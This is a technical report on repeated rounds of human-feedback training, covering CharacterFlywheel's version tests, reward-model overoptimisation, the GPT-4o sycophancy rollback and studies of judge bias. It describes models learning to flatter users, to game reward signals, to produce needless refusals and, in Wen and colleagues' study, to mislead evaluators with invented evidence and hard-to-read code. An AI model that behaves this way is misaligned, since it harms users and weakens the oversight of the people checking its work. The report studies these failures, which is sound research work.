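V4 through V7 won 50.2%, 52.0%, 51.3% and 52.5% of their comparisons with the previous version, respectively. Multiplying the odds for these steps by V3's odds against GPT-4o predicts that V7 would win 43% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, but it won 46.2%. V3's measured win rate of 37.4% against GPT-4o may be a little low, because V3 narrowly beat V2 directly but did worse than V2 against GPT-4o. Starting from V2 and including the extra step gives a prediction of 44.7%, 1.5 points below the measured result. The human results are therefore roughly consistent with steady progress, in steps so small that they would be hard to detect in a single comparison with the previous version.

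Chaining the reward model's judgments gives a very different result. If its four win rates from V4 to V7 described people's preferences, V7 would win about 65% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. Part of the excess may arise because a reward model always picks the same reply from a given pair, while people often choose the slightly worse one. A slight advantage can therefore produce a higher win rate with the reward model than with people. Whatever the cause, the reward model's win rates cannot be used in place of human ones.

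### Eight tests on real users

After the launch, the team judged each version by what users did. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among active users. The table shows the percentage change in each measure, with the wider side of the 95% confidence interval as the margin. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's responses above the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

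| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, user prompts | Reward model, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.5 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| V9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.6 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12 | +0.05 ± 0.45 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
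| V14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 4.0 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat the baseline on breadth, and seven beat it on depth. Only six beat it on both, and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had gains clearly above zero on both.

The largest rise in breadth came from the seventh of the eight versions, and the eighth added very little, so the gains did not shrink steadily. This unevenness would make a plateau hard to recognise, especially since the team was also changing things other than the comparisons.

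If the effects of all eight changes multiplied, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74%. This assumes that each week's effect lasted and would have been the same for users who came later, though users may respond to novelty for only a few days. The researchers caution that model updates do not explain all of the product's growth. Keeping a group of users on an old version throughout would have measured the total effect directly.

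### The failure of V12 and the 65% ceiling

V12 did better than any other version when the reward model judged replies to user prompts. But a randomised test on users showed that their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the reward model rated V11's replies higher on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, which is an example of overoptimisation in a deployed product.

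They then adopted a rule that the reward model should prefer a new version to the old one no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The rule works like early stopping, because the win rate rises as training continues and the team stops at a level where earlier versions had still improved. Unlike a limit on KL divergence, the rule restricts how much better the new policy appears, regardless of how far it has moved.

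The figures give little support for the 65% limit. V11 and V14 both exceeded it on user prompts, and both raised breadth and depth substantially. A strict limit would have blocked these two, which were among the best versions, to stop one bad one. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but V14 reached 68.1%. The versions with the lowest win rates on user prompts, V8, V9 and V15, had some of the smallest gains.

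V12 stands out more clearly in the difference between the two sets of prompts, which was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The team also treats a large difference as a warning, and this seems the better of its two rules. In principle, a real improvement should show on prompts from both sources, while a policy that exploits errors specific to one source may do well only there. But with only one failure in eight tests, almost any unusual feature of V12 would distinguish it from the other versions.

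### Why old reward models failed on new comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons up to a given month usually predicted annotators' choices in the next month poorly. The table shows the percentage of annotators' choices that each reward model predicted in finished conversations from late 2024. Each row adds another batch to the training data.

| Latest training batch | September choices | October choices | November choices | December choices |
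|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Before training on a new batch, the reward models were 56% to 62% accurate on finished conversations and 50% to 55% accurate on live ones, in which annotators talked to the characters themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Training on the batch raised accuracy to between 72% and 74% on finished conversations and between 63% and 67% on live ones.

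Near-ties cannot explain the low scores, because a reward model trained on the batch predicted it well. The scores after retraining would exaggerate the contrast if the tested comparisons were also in the training data. Even so, the reward model had clearly not reached the stability that Wolf and colleagues describe, because each new batch still changed it a great deal after at least ten versions. The reward model agreed with the judges after each retraining, but that agreement did not carry over to the next batch.

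The September reward model's accuracy fell at once, but it was no lower on December's choices than on October's. If the policy had been drifting steadily away from its September behaviour, accuracy should have kept falling. The pattern suggests instead that each batch had its own peculiarities.

The way the team built its pairs could produce such peculiarities. Some replies came from a changing pool of models, and others came from prompting a model to rewrite a reply in a specified way. If one month's rewrites were usually better and shared a recognisable style, a reward model could predict that month's choices by detecting the style, but this wouldn't work the following month. The team removed pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, but it could filter only for the cues it knew about. If this explanation is right, the low scores reflect how narrowly a reward model learns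 from each batch more than they reflect changes in what annotators wanted.

The December model still predicted September's choices as well as the September model had, so pooling prevented forgetting. In the last column, the November model predicted the next batch better than earlier models had predicted theirs. This may be a sign of progress, but one improvement in three steps is not enough to show that the reward models were converging.

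Noisy labels can hide a reward model's improvement, so a team that tests only against single annotators could wrongly conclude that the model has plateaued. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training a reward model on these comparisons raised its accuracy against one randomly chosen annotator from 59.0% to 60.2% at best, but on pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%.

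### The value of recent prompts

Nie and colleagues also tested directly whether recent prompts help. They trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with older ones.

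This is the best evidence in the series that it matters to keep up with the current policy, because the starting model was the same and the team assigned users at random. But it concerns the prompts used in policy training, not the comparisons, so it does not show how much fresh human judgements add. Recent conversations may also have matched what users were discussing that month.

In a chat product, a prompt includes the conversation so far, including replies written by an earlier model, and a policy tends to continue in the same style. To test this, the team removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. An old model's habits can pass to a new one through the conversation history, even when they are not rewarded. The team responded by cleaning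 the prompts as well as the reward.

The choice among recent prompts also mattered. At first the team favoured prompts where the policy's replies scored low on average, assuming these were difficult. But scores from comparisons have no common scale across prompts, and longer conversations received lower ones. The method selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. The team switched to prompts where scores varied widely among replies to the same message. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem suggests that these prompts also give the policy more to learn from.

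### What else changed between versions

New features account for some of the gains that might seem to come from human feedback. V9 added image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, nearly all of V9's 1.73% gain. V10 began to send images without a request, and Nie and colleagues attribute its 2.1% gain mainly to this change. These two versions therefore provide almost no evidence that another round of comparisons increased breadth.

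Changes in training also contributed. The team moved from online DPO, which learns from pairs, to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the scores of all the replies sampled for a prompt. With the same starting model and data, GRPO raised breadth by 1.52%. A series of 405-billion-parameter models that the team developed in parallel also wrote replies for fine-tuning. The deployed 70-billion-parameter model could improve by imitating these larger models, regardless of what its own earlier rounds had achieved.

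Part of V13's 19.4-point rise in depth may be a recovery from V12's 2.9% loss. If V12 was the baseline, that recovery would account for about 3 points.

Comparisons did correct some specific faults. Users who wrote in Hindi often received English replies, and the reward model's bias towards English would have kept rewarding those replies. The team collected extra comparison pairs to correct the bias and added training examples from the failed conversations. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

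Other faults rose and fell. Needless refusals on internal prompts rose from 17.0% at V4 to 29.0% at V5, then fell to 14.6% by V15. On user prompts, they rose again in the last version, from 14.9% to 20.4%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% at V2 to 5.8% at V8, with a temporary rise at V5. These figures support the claim that a team can usually repair a fault once it measures it, which is narrower than Nie and colleagues' description of the process as "fundamentally stable and convergent".

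### Engagement as the target

The test on users was a valuable check because it didn't involve the reward model. But users can spend time talking to a character without approving of it on reflection. Engagement breadth and depth would rise whether users stayed because they enjoyed the conversation, because the character flattered them, or because it always ended with another question.

The team saw this problem on a small scale when it trained models to predict users' reactions. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A policy trained on that signal would learn to flatter, much like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. People also tended to rate the full answer that followed a clarifying question but not the question itself, so the prediction model scored long replies higher than useful questions.

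Partly because of V12's failure, the researchers decided not to use these predictions as a direct reward. They kept only two to help rank sampled replies: whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. The main reward still came from annotators' comparisons, but the annotators, too, were choosing the more engaging reply.

### Skills that the target did not cover

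After being optimised for conversation, V7 scored lower on maths, coding and general knowledge than the Llama model it started from. Its score fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on MBPP, a test of short programs. The drop on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, was smaller, from 83.6% to 79.5%.

Later versions recovered part of the loss in mathematics. V2 scored 35.4% on MATH, and V14 scored 58.7%. Each version started again from a Llama model and used some of Llama's own fine-tuning data, which probably limited the damage. The eight-point jump in MMLU between V2 and V3 looks more like the result of a change in the underlying model or the data mixture than of comparing chat replies, and such a change may also explain some of the early recovery in mathematics.

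Relying on a single benchmark can be misleading. Between V8 and V14, scores on the programming test MBPP fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while scores on HumanEval, another programming test, stayed at 76.2%.

### Ten architects and 90,000 comparisons

Expert feedback can involve far fewer people. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained at Autodesk, a design software company, to lay out floors in apartment buildings. The model produced four plans for each building outline. Ten practising architects rated and ranked the plans, then corrected the best one. Over multiple rounds, each with an updated model, the architects supplied 90,000 comparisons and 10,000 corrected plans.

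The researchers trained on the feedback available at successive points in the project to see how the benefit grew. Performance improved quickly at first and then more slowly. They suggest that a team can use such a curve to decide when more annotation would add little. They note that the curve does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the later feedback was also on plans from better models.

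A program, rather than the architects, checked whether rooms overlapped, stayed inside the outline and filled it, and whether the plan had suitable corridors and living units. The researchers compared policies trained on these checks alone with policies that also used a reward model of the architects' preferences. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the plans. In its comparisons, the reward model made a policy of about 400 million parameters worse but improved larger ones, especially the largest, at 1.7 billion parameters. Gemini's choices matched the architects' on 77.5% of the pairs used to test it, so it is a reasonable but imperfect measure of what their feedback added.

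### Where human comparisons remain in use

The recent projects still use human comparisons for qualities that a program cannot check. Nie and colleagues argue that developers of general assistants can often reward a correct answer automatically, but that no such test exists for a good social conversation. In *FLOORA*, a program handled the geometry and architects judged the design. *Llama 3* already used program checks for code and human comparisons for much else in 2024. These projects do not show what share of training across the industry still depends on people.

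The unit of comparison has also changed in some work on agents, which take many steps to finish a task. *Thomson* (2026) describes preference training for a model that searches for evidence and writes research reports. The developers split completed research runs into decision points. Each training pair contains the steps so far and two continuations, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen continuation may call a search tool where the rejected one answers without looking anything up, or it may keep closer to the evidence when summarising. The developers use these pairs to prepare the model for reinforcement learning and to target known faults, including invented sources.

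## When the judges are wrong: errors that cancel and errors that build up

People who compare answers make some mistakes at random. A judge who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so these mistakes largely cancel when a developer pools thousands of comparisons. Other mistakes favour the same kind of answer across most judges. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, collecting more comparisons only measures that preference more precisely, and the reward model learns to treat agreement as quality.

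### A small bias over ten rounds

Suppose a user asks whether their plan for a bakery is sound. The SFT model has two equally good answers and gives each half the time. One flatters the user, and judges pick it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, so the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.2 points too high. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.2/0.5}$, or 1.49, and its share rises from 50% to 60%.

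If the developer keeps the SFT model as the reference, the model still flatters the user 60% of the time after ten rounds. If each new policy becomes the next reference, each round multiplies the odds again, as in the three-answer example above. After ten rounds the odds are $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1, and the model flatters the user 98% of the time.

Now suppose the judges have no bias, but the developer collects only 100 comparisons of the two answers in each round. The estimated gap then has a random error with a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.2. This error is typically about as large as the bias was, but its direction varies from round to round. Ten biased rounds add up to an error of 2, whereas ten independent errors typically add up to $0.2\sqrt{10}$, or 0.63.

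| Share of the favoured answer (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias, moving reference | 60 | 69 | 88 | 98 |
| Shared bias, fixed reference | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Random errors, moving reference, newest comparisons only | 60 | 64 | 71 | 78 |
| Random errors, fixed reference, all comparisons pooled | 60 | 57 | 54 | 53 |

In the rows for random errors, the favoured answer is whichever one the errors happened to favour, and the total error is one standard deviation. Errors cancel only in the last row. With a moving reference, random errors still push the policy away from an even split, but more slowly than a bias does. Pooling would make this drift a little worse, raising the typical share after ten rounds from 78% to 84%, because the first batch's error then affects every later round.

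Random clicking also brings the scores closer together. If judges click at random a fifth of the time, an answer that should win 73% of its comparisons wins 68%, and the measured score gap falls from 1 to 0.78. Training then changes the policy less, but still in the right direction.

A bias can be very hard to see at first if the behaviour it rewards is rare. If the SFT model flattered the user only 1% of the time, one round with the same bias would raise that to 1.5%, and ten rounds with a moving reference would raise it to 36%.

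### How a shared preference reaches the policy

Researchers call the tendency to affirm a user's view, even against the facts or sound judgment, sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on comparisons increases it. They assumed unlimited comparisons and an exact solution to the training objective, so any error in the result comes from the judges' preferences and not from a shortage of data. In this report's notation, the share of answers that agree with the user's false belief changes by

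$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share before training, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the rest, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. For the bakery, this gives $0.25 \times 0.49 / 1.25$, the ten-point rise in the first round.

Judges influence whether training increases agreement only through pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. A choice between two flattering answers doesn't show whether people prefer flattery. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement if the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, averaged across the mixed pairs, are positive. A majority of wins does not guarantee a positive average. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The log-odds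 are 0.2 in the nine pairs and −2.9 in the other, so the average is −0.11 and training reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation can reverse the result, because it gives more weight to a few answers with extremely high scores.

Judges may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is the most likely to share the belief. If they are right, this matters for the longest records of repeated human feedback, because both Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's Llama 2 annotators judged answers to their own prompts.

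The researchers measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. They then applied rejection sampling to an SFT model's answers. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and decreased on the others. The same training signal can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority, and the average may hide both changes.

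### How much sycophancy comes from comparisons

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's early comparisons in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. This is evidence that human judges favour agreement, but it does not show that the comparisons caused most of the sycophancy in the finished model.

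Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and behaviour, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of 0.3 points.

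Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the advice score rose from 41.2% to 76.6% during fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2% during preference training. A later stage could also matter more than preference training. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after further reinforcement learning with rewards a program could check.

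These results fit those of Shapira and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. If the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, preference training should raise some sycophancy scores and lower others. Averages in percentage points can also understate a change when a score is already high. Tülu 3 echoed users 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% after it, so the share of answers that did not echo the user fell by almost half.

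Yang and colleagues followed each model through a single training sequence, which is the main limitation of their findings for repeated rounds. Over further rounds, an increase of a few points could stay that size under a fixed reference or grow under a moving one. Their findings still weaken one argument for a fixed reference. If the SFT model is already highly sycophantic, a penalty for moving away from it also helps preserve the sycophancy.

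### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

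OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

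A new signal can have this effect even if the old one is as accurate as before. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 1 point lower on users' ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.04 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.09. Neither account gives the actual weights or reports tests of each change on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but this hasn't been proven.

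OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The trial relied on ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so it could have had the same bias as the ratings used in training.

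Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good.

The overall rate of sycophancy can be much lower than the rate on particular topics. The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked its model, Claude, for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

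### Training can make the judges less accurate

The bakery example assumes the judges' bias stays the same in every round. But a policy that learns what persuades people may also make its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check a model's answers from before and after training.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model once against a reward model built from judgements on this task and once against a general one built from people's comparisons of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public website. In the other task, a similar-sized model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students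 had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated how students had checked code in a pilot study.

| | Question answering, task reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
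| Evaluators' error rate before training (%) | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate after training (%) | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Wrong answers approved before training (%) | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong answers approved after training (%) | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators remained careful. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and were paid more for correct judgements. But the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the evaluators thought to try.

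When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was errors in the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. A developer who collected a second round of judgements from these people, under the same time limit, would train on labels that were wrong more often than right. The bias would then be larger than in the first round, and even a fixed reference would not keep the policy at its first-round level.

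But Wen and colleagues ran only one round, with models that were small even by 2024 standards. Their evaluators also judged one answer at a time. Seeing two conflicting answers might have prompted the evaluators to look for the mistake.

### Correcting the examples instead of the policy

Comparisons from unreliable judges can still be useful if the developer uses them differently, such as to improve the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) took this approach in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, where both the examples and the comparisons contained mistakes. In most of their experiments, a small language model wrote the examples and judged the comparisons, and a larger model learned from them. The tasks were mathematics word problems, database queries and following instructions safely.

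Fine-tuning alone produced models that did better than the examples they learned from but still copied some of the mistakes. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. When the researchers replaced the unreliable judge on the mathematics task with one that had the right answers, DPO worked.

The KL penalty explains much of the failure. A weak penalty let the policy optimise for the judge's mistakes, while a strong one kept it close to an SFT model that needed large corrections.

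Iterative label refinement avoids this choice. Each round goes as follows:

1. The developer splits the examples in half and fine-tunes a separate model on each half.
2. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the half it did not see, so that it cannot simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. A judge compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. The developer replaces an example when the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the examples in the main experiments.
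5. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the updated examples.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt say that the examples will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. If only the new answer is right in 100 pairs and only the old one is right in another 100, a judge who is right 60% of the time would correct 60 examples and spoil 40, for a net gain of 20. A judge who is right 41.5% of the time, like the evaluators in the worst case above, would cause a net loss of 17.

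Over six rounds with the simulated judge, this method improved on the SFT model in all four settings and consistently beat DPO. The judge's comparisons contained errors but were still necessary, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced examples without them. They also ran two rounds with people, who had one to two minutes to write each example and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again improved steadily. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a weak penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one.

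People chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the gains may shrink as the examples improve. They also seem to have been fairly good judges, since the results most resembled the simulation with bad examples but reliable comparisons. The experiments tested only DPO, so a separate reward model with PPO might work better with unreliable judges.

Restarting from the pretrained model stops a policy from inheriting its predecessor's faults directly, but the examples can still carry a shared bias forward. Suppose half the examples are flattering, each new model flatters as often as its examples do, and judges choose flattery in 55% of mixed pairs. Without a limit on replacements, 73% of the examples would be flattering after ten rounds, a slower rise than the one to 98% in the bakery example.

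### When the model marks its own answers

Shared errors are hardest to avoid when the judge and the policy are the same model, because a misunderstanding that produces a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. Qi, Baby and colleagues studied this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), using logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. Each puzzle has one correct solution, so the researchers could compare the model's own labels with the true ones. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote several solutions, checked each of them repeatedly, and trained with DPO on pairs in which it had confidently labelled one solution right and the other wrong.

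| Training on the puzzles | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| One self-labelled round | 40.7 |
| Two self-labelled rounds | 43.3 |
| Three self-labelled rounds | 44.1 |
| One round with true labels | 46.6 |
| One self-labelled round, then one with true labels | 53.2 |
| Two self-labelled rounds, then one with true labels | 52.6 |

Three rounds of training on the model's own labels therefore gave a lower score than one round on true labels. The third round may have added nothing. Its score of 44.1% came from the best of four thresholds for how confident the model had to be in a label, and the other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, below the score after two rounds. The gain from self-labelling also came mostly from making the model more consistent, since its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed.

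However, errors from the early rounds could be corrected. In a related experiment, the model trained on puzzles with two or three islanders and then on harder ones with four or five. Its accuracy was 53.3% with true labels in both rounds, and the same with its own labels in the first round and true labels in the second. With true labels first and its own second, accuracy was between 45.4% and 48.0%, close to the 46.6% after the first round. On this task, a developer with enough true labels for only one round would have done better to use them in the second.

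A stronger model can judge its own answers more accurately. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model criticised and revised its solutions before training, it reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. But the puzzles are unusually easy to check. Self-labelling produced much smaller gains on more open-ended mathematical and scientific problems, where a plausible argument can contain a subtle flaw.

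### Judges who want the model to fail

Some judges may choose bad answers deliberately, perhaps because a competitor has paid them to. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended Ferbach and colleagues' analysis of curation to this case. In each round, malicious users make a fraction $\phi$ of the choices, using a different score from genuine users. If the two scores are positively correlated across the model's outputs, the model still converges to what genuine users like best. If the correlation is negative, convergence is no longer guaranteed and quality may oscillate. Adding real data to each round does not restore the guarantee.

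Even without the guarantee, the model can withstand some malicious users. Suppose a good answer scores one point above a bad one, malicious users have exactly the opposite preference, and each person chooses from a very large number of outputs. Wei and Zhang's update rule then implies that the good answer still takes over completely if fewer than 27% of users are malicious. If 30% are malicious, its share settles at 93%, and if 40% are, at 72%. More rounds do not average out the malicious feedback, because it all pushes in the same direction.

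### When another round can correct the error

Repeated rounds can expose the reward model's errors to the judges, as with the overlong answers about bread. This is the usual argument for them, but it holds only if the judges do not share the error and the rounds include enough comparisons that reveal it.

In the bakery example, suppose the judges are indifferent between the two answers, but the reward model predicts that they will choose flattery 55% of the time. With about 400 comparisons of a flattering answer with a candid one, the five-point discrepancy would be twice its standard error. When the policy flatters 60% of the time, nearly half of all random pairs contain one answer of each kind, so the developer needs about 830 pairs. When it flatters 98% of the time, only 3.5% of pairs do, and the developer needs more than 11,000. The developer needs far fewer pairs if it checks for the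 error early, or if an older policy or a person writes the missing candid answers.

The effect of the correction then depends on the reference. If the reference is fixed at the SFT model, equal scores return the two answers to 50% each in the next round, but with a moving reference, equal scores leave the policy unchanged, and it still flatters 98% of the time. Undoing ten biased rounds would then take ten more with an equally strong preference for the candid answer, unless the developer restarted from an earlier model.

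If the judges share the error, the developer needs evidence from people who know more or have more time, or from a test that does not depend on anyone's approval. Such evidence revealed the problem with CharacterFlywheel's V12, when users' behaviour contradicted the reward model. Some errors can be fixed just by changing the judges' instructions or tools. The judges who preferred answers with invented links would probably have stopped if the developer had shown them which links were dead.

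A developer who knows what the bias is can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps it from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. To make this change, the developer subtracts $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of each agreeing answer whenever this amount is positive. In the bakery example, this amount is exactly the 0.2 points of bias. The correction requires a program that can recognise agreement, even when an answer only implies it. Any such program will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn forms of flattery that the program fails to detect.

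## Narrowing of the model's answers

Repeated training can make a model's output less varied even when the judges choose well. Researchers use "mode collapse" and "loss of diversity" for at least three different problems. The model may give nearly the same answer every time it receives a particular prompt, write in one style whatever the prompt, or lose skill at tasks that the comparisons never covered. Each can happen without the others, so a developer has to measure them separately.

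### Counting the answers to one prompt

When a prompt has a few distinct answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the effective number of answers is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy. The formula gives 4 for four equally likely answers, and just above 1 when one of the four has nearly all the probability. The table applies the formula to the earlier example with answers A, B and C.

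| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Moving reference | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The number rises at first because C, the best answer, was also the rarest, so training evens out the probabilities before it concentrates them on C. A developer who checked variety only after the second round would see no sign of the later collapse.

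Real answers rarely repeat word for word, so the developer has to compare meanings. A sentence encoder, a small neural network, turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The embedding distance is the average of one minus this similarity over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of answers. To compute it, the developer divides the matrix of similarities by the number of answers and uses the eigenvalues of the result as the probabilities in the formula above. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.2 answers, and two unrelated answers count as 2.

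Counting distinct words and phrases takes less computation than measuring embedding distance, but it can mislead. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used both measures in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. On a story-writing task, one model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over training, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Style and skill across prompts

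A developer can measure how uniform a model's style is by taking one answer to each of many unrelated prompts and computing the average distance between the answers. Much of that distance comes from differences in subject, so it also helps to measure particular habits, such as the share of answers with a bulleted list, and compare the results with the SFT model's on the same prompts. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts.

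Detecting a lost skill requires testing the model from every round on the same benchmark questions, in subjects the feedback comparisons don't cover. On 1,000 questions with accuracy near 70%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about two points if their mistakes are independent. A fall of three points could be chance, but CharacterFlywheel's 17-point loss in competition mathematics is too large for that. Sampling many answers per question then shows whether the skill is gone. A model that still solves a problem in some of fifty attempts has kept the skill but uses it less reliably.

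### Why training on comparisons reduces variety

One cause is the training objective. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer about dense bread and 40% prefer a long one, and the SFT model gives each half the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the exact solution gives the short answer 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it gives the short answer 99.97% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and shows that it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The reference model, here the SFT model, also biases the result. If it already gave the short answer 90% of the time, training with $\beta$ at 1 would raise that to 93%.

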